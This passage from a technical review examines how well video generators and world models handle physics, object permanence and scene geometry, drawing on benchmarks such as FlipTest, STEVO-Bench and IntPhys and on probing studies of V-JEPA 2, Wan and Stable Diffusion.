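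These results show that the deciding information was in the frame. The autoencoder might still have blurred a difference of a few millimetres, but that can't explain much of the failure. No model solved any of the 15 simulated pairs with a cube on a desk, even the easiest, in which a little over a quarter of the cube hangs over the edge in one picture and almost three quarters in the other. The prompt also specified that the outcome depended on how far the cube hung over the edge.

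To test rendering separately, Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome into the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, and every other model improved too. So the models can often draw both outcomes but don't infer from the picture which one to draw. Rendering is still a problem, though a smaller one. Even with the outcome in the prompt, the best model got only 60.7 per cent of the simulated pairs right, compared with 86.7 per cent of the realistic ones. The judges checked only whether the stated event appeared, so these figures don't show that the motion was correct.

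Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state and only secondarily at rendering. They have direct evidence that rendering is the secondary problem. They only infer that reading the state is the main one, because a model that is told the outcome doesn't have to perceive the state or work out the dynamics. The measuring agent shows that the dynamics are easy for a system that can reason in words about centres of mass, but they may not be easy for a video generator. A video model might also represent the overhang internally but fail to use it, and its output alone would not show this.

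Video models also do poorly when the prompt states the physical detail that decides the outcome, which suggests that reading pixels is only part of the problem. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 319 pairs of prompts for real frames from driving and robot-arm footage. The two prompts in each pair differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates or brakes hard beside a van, and neither gives the result. A vision-language model judged whether the two videos differed as physics predicts, followed the prompts and kept the rest of the scene the same. None of the nine video models scored above 52 per cent, and the open-source ones scored near 28 per cent.

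The prompt supplied the variable, so misreading the picture cannot fully explain those scores. Models did best when the change had a dramatic visible effect, averaging 40.4 per cent for changes in force or speed and 14.2 per cent for changes in surface friction. This resembles the finding on simulated balls, where the features that affected the most pixels had the most influence on the models' output. However, some of the failures may come from poor handling of the text rather than poor physics.

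### Whether the test itself lowers the scores

The AI judges make mistakes, and one agreed with the researchers' own labels on only 79 per cent of 600 videos. FlipTest also counts a frame as wrong if the two judges disagree or find the video unclear, which especially lowers the scores of models that produce broken videos. But judging errors can't explain most of the gap. When the prompts stated the outcome, one of the same judges marked 73.7 per cent of Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's pairs correct, so it can evidently recognise correct pairs at a rate well above 18.3 per cent.

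One video per frame is a small sample. A model that shows the cube falling in 60 per cent of its videos on one side of the boundary and 40 per cent on the other is somewhat sensitive to the boundary, but a single pair of videos would rarely reveal this. The sweeps partly make up for the small sample by pooling many frames, and their flat curves make such a tendency unlikely, at least in the three models tested. Generating several videos from each frame would give a clearer answer. Sadeghi (2026), in *Introducing CaliBench*, describes a related test from the world-model company Odyssey, which checks whether a model reproduces the true distribution of physical outcomes.

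Only 59 of the 300 realistic frames come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, so the researchers inferred the correct outcomes from how the pictures were made rather than observing what happened. Editing could also leave visual clues or create physically odd scenes. The researchers ran every simulated pair in the simulator, so they did observe those outcomes, but simulated pictures may look unlike most of the models' training footage. The models did poorly on both the realistic and the simulated scenes.

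Finally, Luo and colleagues deliberately chose cases near a boundary. The choice is sound for the narrow question of whether the prediction depends on the state, because a model can get cases far from any boundary right by showing whatever usually happens. But 18.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often video models get ordinary scenes right. A model that scores low on these cases might still make sensible predictions for a cup in the middle of a table, and people would misjudge some of the closest pairs too.

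### Missed grasps that turn into successes

Similar errors have practical consequences in robotics, where developers use action-conditioned world models to try out actions without a real robot. These models take a starting picture and a robot's movements and generate a video of the result. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared such videos with film of what really happened. They recorded two types of robot and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the recordings that people controlled, about 40 per cent of attempts failed. In one example, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up.

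All seven models that Duan and colleagues tested tracked the robot's arm or the human hand much better than the object it handled. The benchmark matches visual features in the generated video to those in the film and scores out of 100 how close they are to their true positions. Over the first 30 seconds of video for one robot, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4.

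Part of this gap is weak evidence about how well the models handle physics, because a model is given the arm's recorded movements but has to predict the object's path. Many of the objects are also small, which may make them harder to match. The outcomes are better evidence. In one video, the arm followed its real path closely, with a position score of 80.8, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

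Over complete recordings of about two minutes, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73.5 for position and 60.3 for physical outcomes. But about 40 per cent of the attempts failed, so a model that showed every attempt as a success might also score around 60 for physical outcomes. The scoring seems reliable enough to compare the models, since people preferred the higher-scoring video in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. However, the models differed in both training and design, so the scores don't show which design choice helps.

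*MiraBench* (2026), another benchmark for robot world models, shows that a robot can also appear to succeed at a task in a generated video even when the scene is physically wrong. In one video, a robot seems to put toast into a toaster while several slices melt into a single mass.

A bias towards success may come from the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In such footage, a gripper nearly always lifts an object after closing, much as every red ball in the earlier example was fast. A model can then learn to show a lift whenever the gripper closes, without representing whether the fingers touch anything.

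Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Beyond the Happy Path* by supplying examples of failed grasps. They took successful grasps in a simulator and shifted the gripper's position, angle or timing, which often made it push, tilt or drop the object. Before retraining, the best of five existing models predicted object motion with an error only 10.4 per cent lower than that of a still copy of the first frame, and two did worse than the copy.

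Retraining on a mixture of successes and failures cut the object error of Cosmos 3 Nano by 28.2 per cent, and by 35.0 per cent for objects absent from the new training data. The method also added training signals for the contact area and for points on the object's surface, but most of that gain came from the data alone. The model's error in predicting how the results of two actions differ fell by 43.3 per cent. These gains suggest that a lack of failures in training was a cause of the errors, and that what the model learned applies beyond the objects in the new data. But another model, DreamDojo, became worse at predicting object motion after the same retraining, although it tracked the gripper better.

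A model can show fewer successes without distinguishing success from failure. Xu, Hu and colleagues measured both in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), using Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future frames together with a score for how well the task will go. On one set of simulated tasks, the model gave success-like scores to about 80 per cent of the action sequences that had failed when the researchers ran them. Retraining on altered demonstrations, whose outcomes were each checked in the simulator, reduced this to 38 per cent on average over four runs.

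In the run examined most closely, the model became better at telling successes from failures, as the chance that a random success outscored a random failure rose from about 50 to 74 per cent. However, the share of successes that it wrongly marked as failures also rose, from 31 to 38 per cent.

The improvement carried over partly to two other sets of tasks whose failures were not in the training data, but not to the set LIBERO-10. There, the model gave success-like scores to only 2.5 per cent of the failures, but it also marked more than 99 per cent of the successes as failures.

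## What video models keep of objects that are out of sight

In FlipTest, the deciding facts were visible. In ordinary footage, part of the scene is usually hidden, as when a ball rolls behind a sofa. To continue such a clip correctly, a model has to represent the ball while no pixel shows it. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the ability to keep track of an object's existence and location while it is out of sight. It is a demanding test of world structure because the sofa looks the same whether or not the ball is still behind it.

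### Surprise in infants and in networks

In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers placed a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have touched the box. In the other it swung through the full half-circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. Novelty can't explain this, since they had already watched the full swing many times.

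The violation-of-expectation method compares reactions to a possible and an impossible scene. Some psychologists took its results as evidence for "core knowledge", a set of innate or very early systems for representing objects. The method also suits neural networks, because it needs no spoken answer. IntPhys, a 2019 benchmark, consists of matched pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair contains an impossible event: an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to another place, sometimes in view and sometimes behind a screen.

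Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used IntPhys to test V-JEPA, a video version of the architecture that LeCun proposes as an alternative to predicting pixels. (LeCun is one of the paper's authors.) During training, parts of each video are missing from the input, and V-JEPA's second network, the predictor, estimates the encoder's representation of them from the visible parts. To measure surprise, the researchers gave V-JEPA the first frames of a clip and computed

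$$S = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted representation of the next frames, $z$ is the representation that the encoder computes from the real ones, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. V-JEPA gets a pair right if $S$ is higher on average for the impossible video.

V-JEPA got 98 per cent of the IntPhys pairs right, where guessing would give 50. On two other benchmarks it scored 66 and 62 per cent. VideoMAEv2, a comparable network that predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models of the time did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA had no built-in notion of an object, and versions trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. This counts against the idea that knowledge of objects has to be innate, at least for a machine. However, V-JEPA showed no significant gain over untrained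 networks on solidity or collisions.

V-JEPA's performance on hidden objects is weaker than its headline figure. When it had to judge single videos instead of matched pairs, its error rate for vanishing objects was 8 per cent if they vanished in view and 28 per cent if they vanished behind a screen. For objects that jumped from place to place, the rates were 8 and 44 per cent. People also made more errors when the jumps were hidden, 47 per cent compared with 28 per cent in view. Garrido and colleagues also found that V-JEPA often did best with only two frames of context. They suspected, but did not test, that it might fail to predict the return of a ball that had appeared early in the context and then gone out of sight.

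### Processes that stop behind a curtain

V-JEPA doesn't generate images, so its scores are only indirect evidence about generators. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tested generators with STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks in which something should keep changing while out of sight, such as a match burning, water filling a glass or dominoes falling. Each task starts from a picture and a prompt that starts the process. For ordinary video generators, the prompt also asks for something that hides the scene for a while, such as a sheet of cardboard or a light going out. For generators with camera controls, the camera instead turns away and back.

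The vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the clips. It first checked that the process had started and that the scene had gone out of sight, and the researchers excluded clips that failed either check. It then judged whether the process had continued while out of sight, whether anything broke the laws of physics, and whether the objects and the room were still the same.

| Model | How the scene was hidden | Process continued | No physical violation | Same objects and scene | All three |
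|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Prompt | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | Prompt | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | Prompt | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| LingBot-World | Camera turn | 3.4% | 40.7% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Genie 3 | Camera turn | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | Camera turn | 0.0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The generators fail in two ways. Often a process stops while it is out of sight. For example, an air mattress with an open valve deflates while the light is on but not while it is off. In other clips the object changes, such as a rectangular sponge that is round when it reappears. The high physics scores are partly an effect of the first failure, since the judge looked only for active violations, and a mattress that stops deflating doesn't visibly break any physical law.

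Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro can usually generate the same processes in full view. Averaged over the two models, the process progressed in 84.6 per cent of clips when the scene was visible and 17.4 per cent when it was hidden. Their separate scores in the main test average about 15 per cent, so the comparison may cover a different set of clips. The share of clips that met all three criteria fell from 46.2 to 12.4 per cent. Even in full view, only a little over half of the clips in which the process progressed met all three criteria. For Veo 3 in the main test, the share was exactly half. Hiding the scene seems mainly to stop the process, and the clips in which it continues go wrong about as often as those in full view.

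The instruction to hide the object may itself cause some of the errors. A prompt that asks for a mattress to deflate and for the light to go out describes two events, and a generator may handle two events worse than one. Excluding clips in which either instruction failed removes the clearest cases of confusion, but asking for both events could still make the deflation less accurate in the remaining clips.

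The generators with camera controls receive no written instruction to hide anything, yet the process continued in at most 3.4 per cent of their clips, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Ma and colleagues point out that much of these generators' training footage shows a moving camera in a still scene, which may teach them to freeze the scene whenever the camera moves. A better control would keep both instructions but leave the process in view, for example by having somebody hold the cardboard beside the mattress.

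### Turning the camera away and back

Several newer tests rely on camera movement. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. In a typical case, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and it should be on the bed when the camera returns. Only 2,073 of the videos hid the target object and then showed it again clearly enough to judge. In those, the object tended to reappear in the same state as when the camera turned away.

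Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder for the models than changes of position. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, brought the target back in 73 per cent of its videos, more often than any other model. Its score for the returned object's state was 0.71 out of 1 when the object had moved and 0.56 when it had changed in place. A record of where surfaces were can help a model redraw a room, but it doesn't include later changes.

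*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested these two kinds of memory separately in nine models. HY-WorldPlay did best on all seven measures of whether people, objects and rooms looked the same after the camera returned. On hidden events it scored only 0.29 out of 1, while LingBot-World scored 0.81. But a clip got zero if its event never visibly began, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7 per cent of the events. In clips where the event did begin, it averaged about 0.93.

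These scores are hard to reconcile with STEVO-Bench, where both models almost never continued a hidden process. One possible reason is that the camera sometimes kept the event in view, which doesn't test memory. Lu and colleagues found that LingBot-World followed requested camera paths less accurately than any other model with camera controls, and that its target left the view and returned in only about 6 per cent of videos. Ma and colleagues likewise saw it hold the camera still while an event unfolded.

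The judging may also be too lenient. *World Observer* (2026) criticizes tests such as STEVO-Bench for having a vision-language model rate whether a reappearance looks natural, when the right answer depends on where the object really went. *SceneMemBench* (2026) avoids this by comparing generated views with held-out views of the true scene, but it tests whether models recover what they have already seen, so a model can pass by freezing the scene while it is out of sight.

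### Reading the hidden region directly

The video alone doesn't show whether a frozen mattress means that the model lost the state or that it failed to use it. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) looks inside a model, V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, using simple rendered clips. A ball moves along a row at constant speed. At a set moment it either continues or vanishes, and from then on the strip along its path is missing from the input. The rest of the picture is the same in both versions.

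The predictor fills in a representation $\hat z$ for the missing strip. The researchers compared it with the encoder's representations of the strip in the two complete clips, one with the ball and one without:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

If $e$ is positive, the model's prediction is closer to the clip with the ball, which counts as predicting that the ball is there. Unlike the surprise score for a whole video, $e$ covers only the place where the ball should be and has a separate value every 0.27 seconds. The researchers used 60 scenes for each moment and, as a control, ran the same scenes without ever drawing a ball.

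The results below are for the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2 unless stated otherwise. Just after the ball went out of sight, the model still predicted its presence in 92 per cent of scenes. One step later, at 0.27 seconds, the figure was zero. The smallest and largest versions also stopped predicting the ball within about 0.3 seconds. The model did better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, but from half a second onwards it still predicted the ball in only 41 per cent of scenes on average. Copying the last visible view would have given 97 to 98 per cent.

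On a scale where 0 is the clip without the ball and 1 is the clip with it, the ball counts as "lost" when the prediction falls below 0.5, even if some trace of it remains. After half a second, the prediction for a moving ball was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the control without a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view.

The information is still available in the encoder. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a linear probe could tell from the encoder's activations for the box whether there was a ball inside, with an accuracy of 91 to 100 per cent for the next three and a half seconds. The researchers then opened the box with its inside missing from the input and applied an encoder probe to the predictor's output for that region. It found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second, and in none after longer delays. (The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it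 has direct access to the frames before the box closed. This is weaker than carrying a memory forward in time.)

V-JEPA 2's failure in these scenes therefore lies in its predictor. Xie and Alanwar did not test diffusion models, so it is an open question whether video generators fail in the same way. However, other researchers have found signs of physical plausibility inside diffusion models whose output breaks physical laws.

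### What the masks and the footage teach

The main test hides the strip only after the ball has entered it, and V-JEPA 2 never trained on such gaps. It trained on tube masks, which cover the same blocks in every frame and leave only about a tenth of the picture visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid a block ahead of the ball in every frame, the model kept the ball slightly longer but still lost it within about half a second. When they also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, it kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two versions of the model still lost it within about 0.3 seconds.

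One explanation is that when much of the scene is visible, a predictor fills a gap from the areas around it at the same instant and makes little use of the past. In another experiment, which fits this explanation, the researchers left the strip visible in the last four frames, so the ball came back into view at the end of the gap. The prediction changed only in the step right before the ball reappeared, although its path was now visible on both sides of the gap. But tube masks alone can't explain the short memory, because further training with them lengthened it.

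That further training used a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and natural video. After 16,000 steps with tube masks, the model kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still mostly lost a stationary one. With a mixture that included masks starting partway through the clip, it kept a stationary ball to the end of the test but placed a moving ball where it had last been visible. A similar effect may explain the frozen scenes in STEVO-Bench, where the easiest prediction is that an object stays in place.

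These results complicate LeCun's case for predicting representations instead of pixels. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations and still loses track of the ball when it is out of sight. VideoMAE, whose later version did poorly on IntPhys, reconstructs pixels and also keeps almost no information about the hidden ball, so reconstructing pixels doesn't fix the problem. What a network predicts matters less here than whether its training examples reward it for using earlier frames.

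Cosmos-Predict1, an Nvidia model that generates video by predicting one discrete token after another, has a different gap, which appears when a hidden object's container moves. Xie and Alanwar put a ball in a box, kept the box closed for one or two seconds, and compared the probabilities Cosmos assigned to the opened box with and without the ball. In control clips, the ball left the frame just as the box closed. When the box stayed still, the evidence for a ball inside was stronger than in the control in 97 per cent of scenes after one second and 87 per cent after two. When the box moved, the figures were 53 and 23 per cent.

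How this result looks depends on the control. Compared with clips that never contained a ball, Cosmos seemed to retain information about the ball in the moving box too, in at least 90 per cent of scenes. But it also gave a ball in the box a higher probability when the ball had left the frame. The model had retained that the scene contained a ball, but not that the box was carrying it.

### Teaching containment in 3,000 steps

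Xie and Alanwar taught V-JEPA 2 the missing expectation with little training. They left its encoder unchanged and trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on synthetic clips in which a ball could enter a box that later opened. In most batches, the predictor had to predict the inside of the opened box. Neighbouring pixels at that moment don't show what is inside, so the predictor can lower its loss only by using the earlier frames. The encoder already carried the information, which is probably why so little training was enough.

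Before this training, the model predicted a ball in at most 17 per cent of scenes when the box opened. Afterwards it predicted the ball in every scene, with delays of up to three seconds and with both moving and stationary boxes. It almost never predicted a ball in a box that had not held one. The test clips came from the same renderer as the training clips, which makes the perfect score less impressive. With backgrounds from natural video, the score was 85 to 97 per cent.

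The predictor's learned behaviour is also somewhat rigid. In the open-strip test, the last frames showed that the ball was gone, but the retrained model still predicted the ball in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A model trained instead on natural video, with masks that started partway through the clip, revised its prediction much sooner. The retrained model seems to have learned from the container clips a strong default that hidden balls persist, but not how to weigh later evidence against it.

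A failure that 3,000 training steps can remove is better evidence about the training footage than about the model. Objects in that footage seldom travel inside closed containers and come out again, so the loss has few chances to reward a correct prediction. The failure doesn't show that the architecture is incapable of object permanence, or that predicting representations rules it out.

### When the benchmark rises without the ability

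Container training also raised V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether a better grasp of hidden objects caused the gain, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions of the model on similar clips without the masks over the opened box. In the first version's clips the objects moved normally, in the second's nothing moved, and in the third's every object jumped to a random position in every frame. They also scored IntPhys by two rules. One always gives the model two frames of context, and the other takes the model's lowest surprise over several context lengths.

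| Further training | Expects a hidden moving ball after 1.1 seconds | Expects a ball in a closed box | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0–17% | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Objects move normally | 88% | 0–30% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 18% | 0–30% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Objects jump at random | 58% | 0–30% | 88.7% | 91.0% |

All of these versions scored higher on IntPhys after the training, although none learned containment. With two frames of context, the version trained on motionless scenes did as well as the one trained on normal motion, although it usually lost track of a moving ball. Training on clips in which no object stayed in place for two frames still raised the score by 4.5 points. Part of the gain therefore comes from familiarity with rendered scenes, which look more like IntPhys than cooking videos do. The ranking of the versions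 also depends on the scoring rule.

A benchmark score can also fall while the ability it is meant to measure improves. In a separate experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained the encoder and predictor on film of real hands with a coin added digitally. The retrained model predicted the coin when a hand that had closed around it opened, but not when the coin had been removed before the hand closed. That test had only eight events from clips not used in training. On IntPhys, the two copies trained this way scored 27 and 31 per cent, well below chance.

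Garrido and colleagues found that the choice of mask made little difference to V-JEPA's IntPhys score. Since the choice of mask can determine whether a model keeps a hidden ball, moves it or freezes it, this is another sign that the score measures something broader than object permanence. V-JEPA must still have learned some regularities in how objects behave to show higher surprise for impossible videos, but that doesn't tell us whether the network represents an object while it is out of sight.

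The criticism also has limits. Xie and Alanwar score the released model at 70 per cent with the lowest-surprise rule, far below the 87 to 98 per cent that other researchers report for V-JEPA models. Part of the disagreement between the rules may therefore come from Xie and Alanwar's implementation. Their hidden-strip test also uses only one renderer, one speed and one row of motion. Testing the models on film of real objects passing behind other objects, or of a cups game, would show whether they lose hidden objects as quickly outside these simple scenes.

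## What probes of internal states show

V-JEPA 2's encoder held information about a hidden ball, but its predictor did not use that information. Similarly, researchers can often read a quantity from the activations of an image or video generator that draws the same quantity wrongly. Whether this counts as knowledge of the quantity depends on how much the probe computes itself rather than reads from the activations, and on whether the network uses what the probe reads.

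### Depth inside an image generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for scene geometry in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator trained on pictures without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617, discarding those that were distorted or had no depth, such as black-and-white comics. Two existing vision networks estimated each finished picture's depth and the outline of its main foreground object. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict those estimates from the generator's attention layers at every step.

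They scored the outlines by overlap. For a predicted area $A$ and a correct area $B$, the score is

$$D = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where 1 is a perfect match. For depth they used a root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
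| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoising network (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The untrained network's low scores indicate that training put the information there. The geometry also appeared early. A probe could outline the foreground object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. In one example, the probe recovered the layout of the room by step 5, while a standard depth network failed on the decoded pictures until step 11.

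To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe gave the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. A similar edit to the depth map cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few examples made by hand, adding a second object to the internal depth map made a second object appear in the picture, and moving that object farther back could make it smaller or blurrier.

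Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, these edits are evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads. They are stronger evidence about layout than about accurate geometry, because sliding an object across the picture moves it in only two dimensions, and some of the probes worked on a grid of only 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

### Shadows and lines that don't fit

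Accurate perspective is much more demanding. Take a set of parallel edges in a room, all pointing in the direction $(a, b, c)$, where $c$ is the component away from the camera. In a photograph taken with focal length $f$, their lines all pass through a single vanishing point,

$$\left(\frac{fa}{c},\ \frac{fb}{c}\right)$$

The formula doesn't include an edge's position in the room, so a shelf on the left and a parallel skirting board on the right must line up with the same vanishing point. If one is tilted by one degree, it misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by about 17 pixels. That tilt would barely change a coarse depth map.

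Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether such relations are correct in generated pictures. They trained three classifiers to distinguish generated pictures from photographs without access to the pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the line segments in the picture, and a third an estimated map of its perspective. They also trained an ordinary pixel-based classifier and kept a test set on which it did no better than guessing, to exclude pictures with obvious flaws in texture or colour.

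On the hard sets, the best geometric classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes and 0.84 for outdoor ones. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The classifiers were trained on pictures from Kandinsky 3. They also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from a fifth generator, DeepFloyd.

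A classifier can use any difference in lines or shadows, including harmless ones, such as generated rooms having fewer short edges. Simple statistics of this kind separated the pictures somewhat, but less well than the classifiers did. Maps of the regions that most affected the classifiers' decisions often highlighted real faults, such as two chairs with shadows from different light sources.

Sarkar and colleagues cite the depth result and related findings that generators represent surface orientation and which objects support which, but conclude that generators cannot fully turn this information into accurate geometry. The two results are compatible because a network can represent roughly what is near and far without coordinating edges on opposite sides of a picture.

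*ControlVP* (2025), which introduces a method for correcting vanishing points, reports that Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3.0 and PixArt still get them wrong. Sarkar and colleagues had used the same three generators, so this confirms their finding but doesn't show how the generators of 2026 perform. The work on depth led to similar probes of video generators.

### Running a video generator backwards

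A video generator makes clips from noise, so it has no ready-made activations for a clip that somebody else filmed or simulated. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* gets around this by running the sampler in reverse. The researchers started from the clip's clean latent $Z_1$ and followed the network's estimated velocity $v_\theta$ back to the noise at time 0:

$$Z_{t_k} = Z_{t_{k+1}} - (t_{k+1}-t_k)\,v_\theta(Z_{t_{k+1}},t_{k+1})$$

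An exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which is the point the step is meant to find. The method uses the velocity at the later point instead, and the resulting error shrinks as the steps get smaller. Running the sampler forwards again from the recovered noise reproduced the original clip with minor flaws.

The researchers did this with clips from IntPhys and from InfLevel, another collection of matched possible and impossible videos. At each block of the transformer, they averaged the activations over the whole clip and trained a linear probe to classify the clip as possible or impossible. They trained the probes on 60 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

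The probes on WAN-1.3B, a small version of Alibaba's Wan, were right 81.27 per cent of the time on average at the point halfway between noise and the clean latent. Probes on the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2 were right 71.36 per cent of the time. Probes on the autoencoder latents, before the transformer had processed them, did no better than guessing.

The researchers also used linear regression to recover specific quantities from the activations, using clips of balls in flight from Kang and colleagues' simulator. Generators trained from scratch had failed on unfamiliar speeds in that simulator. The regression recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators they tested. For starting speed, $R^2$ was 0.88 with WAN-1.3B and at least 0.99 with CogVideoX and LTX-Video.

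Probe accuracy depends on how the researchers obtain the activations and on the footage. When they used 20 reverse steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the clip fairly well, but accuracy on WAN-1.3B fell from 82 to 57 per cent. On IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes and moving cameras, every network scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent.

### Where physical variables appear

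The ten-point lead over V-JEPA 2 comes partly from averaging, because both scores are means over all of a network's blocks. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed V-JEPA 2 layer by layer. On IntPhys, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for about the first third of the network, then rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. If a third of the layers score 50 per cent and the rest 82, the average is about 71. WAN-1.3B's best block reached 88.9 per cent, so the two networks' best layers may be much closer than their averages.

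Joseph and colleagues tested which quantities appear at which layers, using rendered clips of a single ball moving in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could detect speed and the size of an acceleration from the earliest layers. They could detect direction only from about a third of the way in, the same depth at which they could first distinguish possible from impossible videos.

If a network worked like a physics engine, it might store the ball's direction once and use it for both tasks. The researchers tested this by comparing the subspaces of activation space that the two sets of probes used. At one layer, the probes for the ball's direction used 136 of 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 13.3 per cent of the space that the plausibility probes used. The measured share was 12.9 per cent, so the two subspaces overlapped no more than chance would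 predict.

This favours the view that networks learn separate pieces of structure rather than one general model of motion. But two of the three kinds of violation in IntPhys are objects that vanish and objects that change shape, and direction helps little in detecting either. Collisions do depend on direction, so a comparison with them would be a fairer test of the idea of a shared variable. V-JEPA 2 is also an encoder and predictor, not a diffusion model, so generators may be organised differently.

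Even the ranking of networks depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with attentive ones, which can relate activations from different moments in the clip. On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. On a second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, the probe had to get both clips in a pair right.

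| Network (best layer) | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

With linear probes, the generator ranked first of these three networks on both benchmarks, but with attentive probes it ranked last. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also used linear probes when it found a lead for generators. That lead may mean that linear probes can read generators' activations more easily, not that the activations contain more physical information.

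### Whether the transformer adds the information

The autoencoder latents scored at chance, which suggested that the transformer itself constructs the physical signal. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows that the latents contain more than the linear probe could find. Ghorbani used a fixed calculation to measure the size of the local change from frame to frame in Wan 2.1's clean latents. A linear probe on the result picked the impossible clip in 78 per cent of IntPhys pairs. This is an easier task than judging single clips, but it shows that the signal was present in the latents.

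A calculation cannot add information about a clip that its inputs lack, so any information about the clip that a probe finds in the transformer's activations must already have been in the latent, the noise and the prompt. The transformer can, however, put that information in a form that a simple probe or the next layer can use easily.

That reorganisation can be substantial. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) simulated clips of balls rolling, colliding or flying through the air, added noise to the clips' latents, and probed three large generators, including the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1. At the highest noise level, where the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal, probes on the input did no better than chance, but probes on the activations of some of the generators could already read speed and direction precisely. For gravity, probes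 on the activations still scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in $R^2$ than probes on the input even when the input was almost clean.

Probes also read the information more accurately from the tokens covering the ball, 1 to 2 per cent of the total, than from an average over the whole clip. The same number of tokens from the opposite side of the picture gave worse readings. A probe trained on a rolling ball still worked when a can replaced the ball. Surface statistics alone would not obviously produce readings that are better at the object's location and still work when its shape changes.

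Results are weaker on ordinary generated footage. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) probed the generator CogVideoX-2B with about 4,500 videos that people had rated for physical common sense. The videos came from seven other generators. The best setting gave an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.537 for the noisy latent.

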